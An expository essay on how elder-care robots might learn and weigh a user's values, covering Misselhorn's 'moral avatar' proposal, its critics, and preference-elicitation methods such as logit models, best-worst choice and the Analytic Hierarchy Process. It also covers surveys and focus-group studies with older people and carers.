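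Another difficulty is that a choice reflects beliefs as well as values. Misselhorn describes the person whom the robot should leave alone as someone who values autonomy and is not very worried about health risks. But Karl may care about his health as much as Ruth does and believe that his heart is fine. If his doctor then finds an irregular heartbeat, he will want more checks, but a robot that has attributed his choices to a low weight for health will go on waiting. Scenarios could avoid some of this by stating the risk, for example that one in twenty men who sit still for this long has fallen ill. A reviewer of the 2019 article pointed out that answers may also depend on whether a scenario concerns the user or someone else.

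### Who fixes the list and who sets the weights

Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, proposed in 2005, would adapt closely to its user but serve only one value, the user's wellbeing. As Misselhorn describes it, the user first fills in a detailed questionnaire about medical history, medicines and habits such as smoking. The robot then tracks pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, and learns which changes in the home affect them. It can ask about chest pain, make an emergency call or give aspirin. Cloos does not consider privacy, although the robot would record and pass on a great deal of sensitive data about a user like Karl.

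To avoid this narrowness, Misselhorn takes the list of values from the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who judge how well a person's life is going by what she can do and be. Capabilities include life itself, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. Misselhorn holds that people need these capabilities to flourish and have a moral claim to them, and for simplicity calls them all moral values. The interviews are then used to work out what each capability means for someone who needs care. Bodily integrity, for instance, might mean having a say in who washes her.

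The fixed list also keeps the robot from satisfying just any preference its user has. If insulting his neighbour would cheer Karl up, the robot should not help him do it.

The user sets the weights because reasonable people disagree about moral questions, which Rawls called reasonable pluralism, and so have a right to decide for themselves. Misselhorn rejects rule by experts for the same reason. Misselhorn adds the principle of normative individualism, which says that anyone making a moral decision must justify it by the concerns and interests of the people it affects. Moral decisions in home care mostly affect the care recipient.

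However, people disagree about which values belong on the list, as well as how to weigh them. A devout woman may care most about keeping the Sabbath and want no machine to speak to her that day. The capabilities approach would treat this as one way of living by her own idea of the good, which may greatly understate what it means to her. The interviews can add detail, but they take place before the robot reaches her home, and mostly with other people, so she can't add the Sabbath to the list herself.

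### The moral avatar

Misselhorn writes that the robot ideally becomes a "moral avatar", a representation or extension of its user's moral character. It might protect the user's autonomy better than relatives or carers do, since they may be tempted to impose their own moral views. Ruth's daughter, for example, may be so frightened of another stroke that she calls the doctor sooner than her mother would like.

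One worry is that people give up some of their autonomy when they hand moral decisions to a machine. For Kant, the capacity to choose moral principles and act on them is the source of human dignity. Misselhorn answers that the robot decides only when the user can't, and that training it exercises the user's moral judgement. The first point fits a woman who is asleep or unconscious, but it fits the medical data less well, since Ruth is awake and can decide for herself whether the clinic gets her blood pressure readings.

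Misselhorn prefers asking a person explicit questions about her values to having a robot infer them by watching her, because watching might violate her privacy. But Misselhorn also wants the robot to keep refining its profile of her values through its dealings with her, so it would still do some watching after the training phase.

The main safeguard against a mistaken profile is the user's power to override the robot. An unconscious user can't use it, and an override can't recall data that the clinic has already received. The robot may also misinterpret an override. When Ruth sends the robot away on a Tuesday afternoon, she may have changed her mind about being checked on, or she may just have a visitor.

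The robot would follow its user's values without reflecting on them. Misselhorn counts this as a strength, because a robot that could question its moral decisions, or choose immoral ones, would put the user at serious risk. But this lack of reflection also means that the robot would act on any low opinion the user has of herself.

### Preferences lowered by circumstance

Some people ask for less than they deserve because poverty, oppression or other bad circumstances have lowered their expectations. Philosophers call preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences. Misselhorn's examples are old people who believe that they do not deserve certain treatments or, at the extreme, that they have no right to live because they feel useless to society. A moral avatar that faithfully followed such a person's values would treat her as badly as she thinks she deserves.

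Misselhorn rejects letting experts decide instead, since that would ignore reasonable pluralism. The proposed remedy is for researchers to discuss older people's views with them as well as record those views. Ethicists can join these discussions. The capabilities approach also helps, because it keeps health on the list even if some participants think they have no claim to it.

This protects the list but does little to protect the weights, which come from one person answering questions on a screen. Suppose Ruth's neighbour chooses "do not call anyone" in every scenario because she does not want to be a bother. The software would infer that she values her autonomy. A good interviewer would ask her why she chose it, so one improvement would be to turn the training phase into a conversation with a nurse or counsellor.

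Another option would be to guarantee a minimum level of protection for health, whatever the user's profile. That would fit the idea that people have a moral claim to these capabilities. But it would also overrule Karl, who wants to be left alone for reasons unrelated to low self-worth. The robot can't distinguish him from a user with low self-worth by their answers.

### Whom the robot is for

Misselhorn restricts the design to people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. They want to stay at home, and they can't afford a human carer or don't want one in the house. They also lack the technical skill to set up a complicated machine to follow their values, so the robot has to ask them what they value. Each robot serves one user, and Misselhorn does not intend the design for care homes. The values of the user's relatives and carers do not count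 as long as she has the mental capacity to decide.

These conditions exclude many people who need a lot of care. Brian Marquis, the man in New Hampshire with a Stretch robot at home, has dementia, so this design would not suit him. Couples with conflicting preferences are also a problem. If Ruth's husband naps on the sofa beside her and hates being woken, the robot can't speak to her after an hour without disturbing him.

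People may also leave the target group after the robot has learned their values. If Ruth develops dementia, her old profile could serve as a kind of advance directive. But she has been correcting the robot all along, and Misselhorn gives no rule for when it should stop accepting her corrections.

### What researchers have built so far

Misselhorn wrote in 2019 that the approach "has not yet been realized", and in 2024 reported that versatile domestic care robots existed only as prototypes. The 2024 article still presented the moral avatar as a suggestion. Neither article contains a finished set of scenarios, any software or a test with users.

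In related work by other researchers, *Value preference profiles and ethical compliance quantification* (2024) considers people with dementia, who may be unable to state their preferences. The researchers interviewed 27 people with dementia and family carers, derived several typical value profiles and applied them in a computer simulation. Schicktanz and colleagues, who describe the wider project, say the aim was to measure how well an assistive system complies with people's values. In one simulation of a nursing home, the safety score falls as residents spend more time disoriented. With typical profiles, a person does not have to give a full set of answers herself, but someone else may then have to decide which profile fits her.

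*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) is closer in form to Misselhorn's proposal. Each user has an ethical profile that ranks moral considerations separately for each context. Users can state their profile when they register, or the robot can adapt a default profile or learn one from feedback. In one example, Alice gives the highest priority to people with health conditions, while Bob gives it to anyone with a small child.

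Separate rankings would suit Karl, who wants different treatment in his armchair and in the bathroom. The rankings can also be partial, so the robot can leave two considerations unranked if it does not know which matters more to the user. But this framework concerns service robots that face interruptions, not care at home. No published system appears to have taken older people through the whole sequence, from interviews to a robot that they correct in daily use.

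### Whether autonomy is the right aim

According to Misselhorn, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh was the first to apply the capabilities approach to care robots. But he has also made one of the main arguments against robots of this kind. *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) lists criteria for good care, including plenty of human contact, the involvement of relatives and friends, and a patient who accepts some vulnerability and dependence. Coeckelbergh thinks some people value their independence so highly that they would rather depend on a machine than on another person. They hope this will preserve their dignity, but they risk losing it because depending on other people is part of being human.

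On this view, machines are acceptable in care as tools, but not when they appear to take over care tasks as agents. Coeckelbergh also sees a danger for carers, because modern organisations already divide care into small, standardised tasks that make nurses work like machines, and automation may take this further. Coeckelbergh therefore advises against making artificial agents more ethical and would look for a better role for machines.

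A moral avatar is hard to classify by this test. Karl may experience it as a tool that extends his own will, not as a substitute nurse. But he may also have chosen it because he did not want a nurse in the house, in which case he is the kind of person Coeckelbergh worries about.

Misselhorn replies that this view risks patronising people in need of care, because it does not accept their wish for autonomy as a genuine moral claim. She adds that nobody should have to use a care robot, and that using one must not lead to isolation. The reply convincingly defends Karl's right to choose, but Coeckelbergh can accept that right and still think Karl will get worse care. Misselhorn concedes that technology alone can't solve the problems of elder care, and suggests letting more care workers immigrate.

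Several other works reject the idea that a person must be either autonomous or dependent. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* argues that nobody can live or pursue goals alone, so achieving autonomy requires recognising vulnerability. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* draws on care ethics to describe people as socially embedded, but also rejects undue paternalism. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* extends the idea to people with dementia. When they can no longer express their preferences, others can still take those preferences into account.

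If this is right, Misselhorn can keep autonomy on the list but needs to define it better. In the immobility scenario, leaving the person alone counts as respecting her autonomy, and intervening counts against it. But ringing a friend who drives Ruth to choir practice may do more for her autonomy than leaving her alone all afternoon.

*Why care resists coding* argues instead from virtue ethics that what matters in care is how and why someone does it, and that a system imitating caring behaviour is not answerable for how it interprets a patient's vulnerability. Misselhorn agrees that the robot can't bear responsibility, because it has no consciousness or free will and is a moral agent only in the sense that it processes morally relevant information. This leaves open who would be responsible if Karl died in his armchair while the robot followed his profile. Karl chose the priorities, but a programmer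 decided how to turn them into minutes.

### Whether robots need moral reasoning

Some critics doubt that a robot needs to weigh values at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, analyzes the speech and breathing of emergency callers for signs of a heart attack and passes the result to the operator, who makes the decision.

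Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would make robots safe the same way as other dangerous machines, by adding safety features, like the guard on a lawnmower, or by restricting where people use them. They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, but would let academic research continue.

This makes sense for many care machines, but it does not settle the armchair case. The safest robot there would watch constantly and call for help early, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins insist that ethics is more than safety. Corti is also a poor model for this case. Someone who rings an emergency number has already asked for help, so she loses little if the software passes information to the operator. Ruth's robot has to decide whether to involve another person at all.

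Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also imagine an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They find it unclear whether a good robot would fetch it, and conclude that it is hard to build robots that judge people's requests. Misselhorn's robot would decide based on how this person weighs health against autonomy, without having to settle whether a fourth glass is right in general. For Karl, it would probably fetch the wine.

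But Karl could also tell the robot what he wants, for example to wait three hours, speak to him once and then ring his brother. To follow this instruction, the robot needs a timer but no model of his values. For foreseeable situations, such instructions are simpler than an inferred profile and easier to check. The profile is needed only for unforeseen situations, where it is also hardest to tell whether the robot has understood him. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put the burden of proof on those who want to build moral machines. That seems fair here, and it would mean showing that a profile handles unforeseen situations better than a cautious default does.

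They also fear that people who leave moral reasoning to machines will become worse at it. The training phase does require some reasoning from the user, at least at the beginning.

### Control by a person at a distance

Another alternative is a robot that a person operates remotely. Misselhorn considers this as a way to give the user as much autonomy as possible, but objects that such a robot could not remind the user to take a medicine she is about to forget. This is a good objection if the user operates the robot herself, but it does not apply if a nurse or relative operates it, because they can remember the medicine for her.

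Remote carers have other drawbacks. Somebody has to be available at all hours, which makes little sense if robots are being used because there are too few carers. The carer has to look at Ruth through the robot's camera to judge whether she is asleep or ill, and may disagree with her about how much risk is acceptable. Neither arrangement is clearly better for dignity. *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (2019) argues that robot-based, robot-assisted and teleoperated care can each respect a person's dignity in different ways.

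A value profile might work best if the two were combined. The robot would handle ordinary afternoons and hand over to a person when it was unsure. The profile would determine when that person could switch on the camera. Ruth's profile might allow this as soon as she failed to answer, and Karl's only after the robot had come over and spoken to him twice.

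## How choices among scenarios yield a ranking

Misselhorn's articles give no formula for inferring a user's ranking of values from that user's choices. Economists have long used a formula to predict which product or train people will choose, and it also works for a robot's options. One can also use it to see how little a few answers establish about a person.

### Scores, weights and the chance of a choice

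The designer first scores every option on every value. Doing nothing scores 0 throughout. Speaking to someone in her armchair might score +1 on health, since it could reveal an illness early, and −1 on autonomy, since she wanted to sit undisturbed. An option's worth to a particular user is the weighted sum of its scores:

U(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

People don't always pick the option that is worth most to them. They get tired, misread a question or find two options almost equally good. A logistic rule allows for this by giving the chance that someone picks option a over option b:

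P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(a) − U(b))))

- a and b are the two options, and n is the number of values.
- sᵢ(a) is the score of option a on value i.
- wᵢ is the weight that the user gives to value i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
- U(a) is the worth of option a to this user.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718….
- β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and at a very high β she almost never picks the worse one.

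If β is 5, for example, a user picks the better option 73% of the time when it leads by 0.2 and 92% of the time when it leads by 0.5. To build a profile, the software searches for the weights and the β that make the user's answers most probable.

The armchair case has four options, so it needs a version of the rule called multinomial logit. The chance of picking a is then e^(βU(a)) divided by the sum of that expression over all the options. This version is well known to give implausible predictions when some options are close substitutes. Suppose a user choosing between waiting and ringing her daughter is equally likely to pick either. If the designer adds "ring her son", and the user considers that just as good as ringing her daughter, the rule predicts that she will choose each option a third of the time. More plausibly, she would still choose waiting half the time and split the rest between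 the two calls. The list of options in a scenario can therefore distort the weights that the software infers.

The related Bradley-Terry model is simpler and gives each option a single positive score. If waiting has a score of 3 and speaking a score of 1, the model predicts that people will choose waiting three times out of four. Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), used this model to turn 8,092 choices between pairs of kidney patients into weights for eight types of patient. They estimated the scores directly and also from the patients' three attributes. The second method is closer to what a care robot needs. In a simulated kidney exchange, an algorithm that used the weights matched more of the high-scoring patients with donors. But Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores, as *Aligning with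 Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out. Pooling makes sense for a public waiting list, but a care robot needs its own user's weights and has perhaps twenty of her answers to estimate them from.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also represent a person's value system as a weighted sum. They tested their learning methods on two simulated problems, one about firefighting and one about choosing a route through a road network. The route problem was harder in one respect because its values were correlated. Care scenarios therefore have to vary the values separately. If every option that protected health also reduced privacy, no one could tell from the answers how a user weighs health against autonomy.

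Someone also has to supply the scores, and users may disagree with the designer's. One user may find a voice from across the room far more intrusive than a camera, while another feels the opposite. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes how to learn the scores from people's own judgements. For each value, people say which of two alternatives serves it better, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their answers into scores. Another set of comparisons then yields the weights. A robot using this method would ask both "Which of these respects your privacy more?" and "Which of these do you want?" Although this roughly doubles the number of questions, it seems worthwhile for privacy and dignity, because the engineers and caregivers in Landuyt's interviews understood the same care values differently.

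### What the order leaves open

Vera, another fictional user, wants her robot to leave her alone in her armchair but is happy for it to send her blood pressure readings to the clinic. Speaking to her scores +1 on health and −1 on autonomy, and she chose to have the robot wait, so she ranks autonomy above health. Sending the readings scores +1 on health and −1 on privacy, and she chose to have them sent, so she ranks health above privacy. Her two choices give a complete ranking of the three values, with autonomy first, health second and privacy third.

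Many sets of weights fit this ranking. The table compares a moderate set, with 0.5 for autonomy, 0.3 for health and 0.2 for privacy, and a lopsided set, with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot should act when the total is positive.

| Situation | Effect of acting | Moderate weights | Lopsided weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still for an hour | Health +1, autonomy −1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so wait | 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, so wait |
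| High blood pressure | Health +1, privacy −1 | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, so send | 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, so send |
| Signs of a stroke | Health +3, autonomy −1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so intervene | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so wait |

Both sets reproduce everything Vera has told the robot, but they lead to different decisions about whether to intervene when she may be having a stroke. Her ranking therefore does not settle severe cases, where a mistake does the most harm. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's aims from their behaviour. Many aims can explain the same behaviour.

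Asking the armchair question again would help only a little. If β is 5, Vera should choose waiting 73% of the time under the moderate weights and 92% of the time under the lopsided ones, so how often she chooses it gives some evidence about her weights. But β is also unknown, and a less consistent Vera with a β of 2 would also choose waiting 73% of the time under the lopsided weights. People can also give different answers to the same moral question on different days, a problem that *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) examines.

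A better scenario keeps the loss of autonomy at −1 and raises the health score. Vera should want the robot to act once that score exceeds her weight for autonomy divided by her weight for health. This ratio is about 1.7 for the moderate weights and 3.5 for the lopsided ones. A scenario with health +2 would therefore distinguish the two sets of weights, as would the stroke scenario. If she wants the robot to act at +3 but not at +2, the ratio lies between 2 and 3 and both sets are wrong.

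One answer can't settle which set of weights is right. Suppose the software initially assigns equal probability to the two sets, with a β of 5, and Vera then says that the robot should wait even when there are signs of a stroke. The chance of that answer is 12% under the moderate weights and 62% under the lopsided ones, so the probability that the lopsided set is right rises from 50% to 84%. That leaves a one in six chance that she answered carelessly and would want help, so the robot should ask her again before acting on her answer.

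The model also assumes that three units of health are worth exactly three times as much as one, and that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. Some people don't think this way. A man who wants no camera in his bathroom under any circumstances is following a rule, not giving privacy a high weight. Software that estimates weights will still predict that he would accept a camera if the risk were high enough.

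### Waiting because a fall seems unlikely

Karl told his robot to wait because he thinks his heart is fine, and the formula shows how the robot could misread him.

Suppose the designer believes that one person in twenty who sits still for this long is ill, and scores prompt help for an ill person at +20. Speaking to the person then has an average health benefit of 20 × 1/20 = +1, the score used in Vera's scenario. Vera accepts the one-in-twenty estimate. With the moderate weights, she chooses waiting because she cares more about autonomy.

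Karl cares more about health than autonomy, with weights of 0.3 for autonomy, 0.5 for health and 0.2 for privacy. But he puts his own risk at one in fifty, so for him the benefit is 20 × 1/50 = 0.4. Speaking is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, so he too chooses waiting. Software that assumes a benefit of +1 will wrongly conclude that he ranks autonomy above health.

If the scenario states the risk, and Karl accepts it, speaking to him is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so his answer changes, while Vera's stays the same. The scenario writer can also vary the stated risk. Karl should want the robot to speak to him once the risk exceeds 3%, and Vera once it exceeds about 8%. These switching points show how each of them weighs autonomy against health, so varying the risk helps with the missing weights as well as with the beliefs. Varying the risk also lets the robot use better information than its user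 has. When Karl's doctor finds an irregular heartbeat, the robot can raise its estimate of his risk without changing his weights.

Karl may not accept the stated risk. He may read "one man in twenty" and think the other nineteen are men like him. The robot could ask for his own estimate and use that in the formula, or the scenario could begin with a doctor telling him that his heart is weak. He may also hold beliefs that the scenario's figures don't cover, for instance that his brother will panic if the robot rings or that an ambulance crew will break down the door again, so a good scenario includes what happens after the call.

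Researchers who study choices between kidney patients have run into the same problem. One partial remedy they have found is to pick features that don't suggest anything about each other. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) varied a patient's life expectancy together with a feature that gave participants no clue to it. This is hard to do in the armchair case, because a longer time without movement makes both the illness more likely and the intrusion more reasonable.

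The other remedy is to ask for reasons. The interviewers in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) first asked each participant which features of a patient mattered. They then presented two patients who differed on only two of those features, one favouring each patient, and encouraged participants to explain their judgements. If a robot asked Karl why he chose waiting, he would probably say "because there's nothing wrong with me", which is recognisable as a belief about his health without a statistical model.

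### Other ways to ask

Choosing between two options is easy to understand and resembles the decision the robot will face, but each answer gives little information. Researchers can use several other formats, including the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method from management science.

| Method | What the person does | What it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks one of two options | An order, and weights if the stakes vary | Needs many questions |
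| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of several options | The same, from fewer questions | Harder for someone who tires easily |
| Direct rating | Rates each value, say from 1 to 10 | A number for each value | Costs nothing to rate everything highly |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | Says how many times more important one value is than another | Weights | Asks about values in the abstract |

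Best-worst choice is efficient. If Vera looks at the four options in the armchair case and picks waiting as the best and ringing her daughter as the worst, her two answers settle five of the six pairs. Only the ranking between speaking and approaching remains open.

Ratings are quick to collect but are weak evidence about conflicts, because a person can give autonomy, health and privacy nine out of ten each. Making people choose only a few values prevents this. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a planned robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy. For each of the robot's six tasks, residents, staff and relatives chose the three most important values from 14 cards and explained why. Their choices show that different tasks bring different values to mind, but not whether someone who picked both safety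 and privacy would give up one for the other.

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, respondents state the ratio directly, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose Vera says that autonomy is twice as important as health, health twice as important as privacy, and autonomy four times as important as privacy. The ratios for autonomy, including the comparison with itself, are 1, 2 and 4, and their geometric mean is 2. The means for health and privacy are 1 and 0.5. Dividing each mean by their total of 3.5 gives weights of 0.57 for autonomy, 0.29 for health and 0.14 for privacy.

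A person's ratios often contradict one another, so researchers calculate a consistency ratio, which compares the contradictions with those in random answers. *Key Performance Indicators for Service Robotics in Senior Community-Based Settings* describes this ratio as a check on whether judgements are logically coherent. Thomas Saaty, who devised the method, recommended a limit of 0.1.

Kim, Park and Ryu (2022), in *Social Values of Care Robots*, applied the method in South Korea. They interviewed 24 care recipients and caregivers, who had watched a ten-minute video of robots that help with lifting, meals, toileting and pressure ulcers. From the interviews they derived ten social values. A group of thirteen experts, made up of researchers and other professionals, care-facility staff and government officials, then compared the values.

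| Branch | Value | Weight from the experts | Weight if every comparison were a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Providing essential care | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Labour | Competent caregiving | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Labour | Security in the workplace | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Health | Independent living | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Health | Function, health and safety | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| Health | Autonomy and needs | 0.065 | 0.056 |
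| Innovation | Technological innovation | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Innovation | Organisational innovation | 0.068 | 0.167 |
| Economy | Labour- and health-related benefits | 0.196 | 0.167 |
| Economy | Development and management costs | 0.066 | 0.167 |

The autonomy and needs of care recipients came last, with technological innovation getting almost three times as much weight. Much of this difference comes from the structure of the hierarchy. At the top level, the experts compared social, innovative and economic values. Social values then split into labour and health, with three items each, while innovative and economic values had only two items each. An expert who rated everything equally important would therefore still have given technological innovation three times the weight of autonomy, as the last column shows. Autonomy scored slightly above that equal-importance baseline, while costs and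 organisational innovation scored far below it. Autonomy also came last among the three health values, but by a small margin (0.302, against 0.345 and 0.353).

Kim and colleagues accepted consistency ratios of up to 0.2 and encouraged some experts whose answers might exceed that limit to revise them. The limit is loose enough to accept an expert who says that autonomy is three times as important as health and that each is exactly as important as privacy, since those answers give a ratio of only about 0.12. Asking people to revise also has a drawback, because a contradiction may mean that the person hasn't made up their mind.

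None of the thirteen participants was a care recipient, and they were asked what society gains from developing care robots. So the ranking can't be used to decide how a robot should treat Vera, and it would be a mistake to program a robot with the weight of 0.065 for autonomy.

### What 4,314 people in Japan chose

Surveys can also offer people a realistic choice without mentioning the values. Bertrand Achou and colleagues did this in an internet survey of 4,314 people in Japan aged 55 to 75. *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the results. Each person chose between two nursing homes that differed only in how they provided care. Humans provided all the care in one home, while in the other, robots and information technology provided a substantial share of it in one domain (communication, monitoring or help with moving around), which the researchers assigned at random.

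Respondents chose the home with robots in 65% of cases. Acceptance was highest for help with moving, lower for monitoring and lowest for communication. Because respondents were randomly assigned to domains, these differences reflect the domains rather than the people asked about them. On average, respondents were willing to pay 8% more than the typical nursing-home fee for a home with robots. People who had heard of care robots were more willing to accept them and to pay for them, but awareness was not randomised, so it may not be the cause.

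The survey measures acceptance, so the lower figure for monitoring doesn't show that people weigh privacy against safety. Someone might reject the monitored home because a sensor feels intrusive, or because they doubt that it works. Someone else might choose it because a sensor gives them more privacy than a night nurse who opens the door every two hours. One participant in the Korean interviews expected to feel "less shameful" with a robot than with a human caregiver. Researchers therefore don't know the formula's score for privacy, or even whether it is positive, so they can't work out privacy's weight.

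Most respondents were also imagining a nursing home they did not yet need. An average can't guide a particular robot, since about a third of the choices were for the home without robots.

An experiment that varies several features at once can estimate a weight for each. *The value of social robots supporting informal care* (2026) reports one with 800 relatives and other informal caregivers, half in Hungary and half in Poland. They repeatedly chose between two robots that differed in appearance, size, function, remote monitoring, emergency calls and monthly cost. The researchers used a multinomial logit model to estimate the weight of each feature. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one euro of monthly cost gives its value in euros a month. The Hungarian caregivers valued remote monitoring at 119 euros a month and a built-in emergency call system at 124, while the Polish caregivers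 valued them at 94 and 70.

These are prices for features, and a feature can serve one value and harm another. The 119 euros for remote monitoring combine whatever peace of mind the caregivers gain with any objection they have to the loss of the monitored person's privacy. The same design would work for a care robot if the features were the things at stake, such as a stated risk of lying undiscovered for three hours, the number of interruptions a day and who can see the camera image. The respondents would have to be the people the robot will watch.

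### From a profile to an action

Once the robot has Vera's profile and treats it as reliable, it still has to choose what to do, and most care tasks involve a series of connected steps. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for choosing among such series and illustrates it with an extremely simplified care robot that orders and serves a meal. The software is a BDI agent, which has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and selects from a library of plans. The programmer marks each plan with its effect on four of the user's values, and the software adds up the effects along each complete course of action.

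| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

The local pizza's score of −3 takes uncertainty about the weather into account. Eating the pizza scores −5 on health. Walking to the shop scores +4, but only in good weather, which has a 50% probability, so it adds 2 on average. The software stores beliefs, such as the chance of rain, separately from values, such as the importance of health.

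A ranking alone could pick a meal from this table. The robot would choose the meal that scores highest on the user's top value and move to the next value only to break a tie. A user who puts desire first and health second gets the local pizza, because the two pizzas tie on desire and the local one scores higher on health. Putting health first gives the frozen meal, and putting wealth first gives toast. But a robot that puts wealth first would serve toast every day to save six units of money, regardless of the effect on the user's health.

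Cranefield and colleagues use weights instead, and let them change with circumstances. Each value has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing serves that value. The software chooses the course of action that minimises this sum over all the values:

salience × (target − level after the action)²

Salience is how much the value matters for the task. A value that has reached its target adds nothing to the sum. Squaring the shortfall makes a large one much more urgent than a small one, so someone who has eaten badly all week should get a healthy meal, while someone who has eaten well can have cake on their birthday.

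In the main example, all four values have the same salience and a target of 100. The current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is the local pizza, which their solver found in about a quarter of a second. By the published figures, though, the frozen meal is better. The pizza leaves shortfalls of 53 in health, 40 in wealth and 71.5 in sustainability, and their squares add up to about 9,521. The frozen meal leaves shortfalls of 40, 27 and 65, which give 6,554. The pizza is better only on desire, which is already above its target, so there must be an error in the example or its encoding. The other results are easier to follow, with the frozen meal winning when all four values are equally important at that moment and toast winning when money overrides everything else.

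The method has not been tried with users. A programmer supplied the targets, salience and effects, though the salience could come from answers to scenarios instead. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more recent approach that learns the weights from comparisons and trains a single policy that takes them as an input. A robot with such a policy could switch from Vera's weights to Karl's without relearning its tasks.

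Levels that rise and fall would suit parts of the armchair case. If the robot has already disturbed Vera twice today, her level for autonomy is low, and a third interruption should count as a greater harm than the first. Health is different, because a stroke is no less dangerous after a week of good meals. If Vera's level for health were above its target, a small loss of health would not count in the formula. The designer would therefore have to assign emergencies a loss large enough to push the level far below the target, or keep them out of the sum.

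## Older people and carers discuss conflicts over a robot

Heather Draper, a bioethicist, and Tom Sorell, a philosopher, gave four stories about a care robot to groups of older people, relatives and professional carers, and let them discuss what should happen. Vera and Karl, by contrast, had answered alone from a fixed list of options, and no relative or nurse had a say. Draper and Sorell's study was part of ACCOMPANY, a European project that, according to CORDIS's *Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years*, ran from 2011 to 2014 and cost about €4.8 million. The project's engineers adapted Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with an arm, for people who live alone and can still make their own decisions but are becoming frail and forgetful.

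### The case for putting autonomy first

Before the groups met, Draper and Sorell (2012), in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms for the development and use*, proposed six values for such a robot:

- Autonomy: setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them.
- Independence: acting on those choices without other people's permission, help or resources.
- Enablement: having the means to act on them, which may require relearning a lost skill.
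- Safety: being able to avoid pain and harm.
- Privacy: living as one chooses without being watched.
- Social connectedness: seeing friends and family regularly, and meeting strangers safely if one wants to.

A woman who decides to bathe every morning but needs someone to help her into the bath has autonomy without independence.

When the values conflict, Draper and Sorell normally put autonomy first because, they argue, older people are adults. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, but his family still has no right to choose his friends. Poor mobility and a worsening memory do not take away a person's freedom to choose friends at 45, so they should not take it away at 80 if the person can still make decisions.

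Many risks are small, so the user's autonomy takes priority over safety up to some threshold of serious harm. A user may prefer a week of bruises to a week in a chair, and should be able to switch off the robot's reminders to use a walking frame. But the robot should refuse to drop its user from a balcony, and it may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. This approach is less rigid than a strict ranking, but someone still has to set the threshold, and Draper and Sorell concede that a fall that is minor for a 45-year-old may be more serious for a 90-year-old.

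They also consider whether a person's autonomy should count for less as relatives give up more to look after her. They reject this for the ACCOMPANY robot, since its users are only moderately frail, and put the burden of proof on the carers.

### How the groups worked

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Nine groups consisted of older people, aged 62 to 95, six of informal carers and six of formal carers (Jenkins and Draper, 2015, *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*). Most participants had already encountered the robot, and those in Birmingham watched a video of it.

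The researchers chose group discussion because they expected people to find values hard to discuss in the abstract and to say more when reacting to one another. Facilitators first let each group talk freely about a story, then turned to prepared questions, such as whether the robot should turn off a woman's television until she got up.

### Marie and Frank

In one scenario, Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around. Several times a day, her robot suggests walking to the window, but she usually stays in her chair because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. The nurse wants her to go to the kitchen with the robot, but she sends it to fetch her water. She appreciates its reminders about antibiotics but not the ones about raising her leg, which she sometimes lowers so that the cat can sit on her lap. When the nurse asks whether she is moving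 more, she falsely says yes. Marie's autonomy and privacy conflict with her health and future independence.

Participants welcomed the medication reminders but objected to a robot that tried to force compliance, for instance by standing in front of the television. Some feared that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her water. A Dutch professional carer wanted Marie to be able to change the schedule so that a walk need not interrupt a favourite programme.

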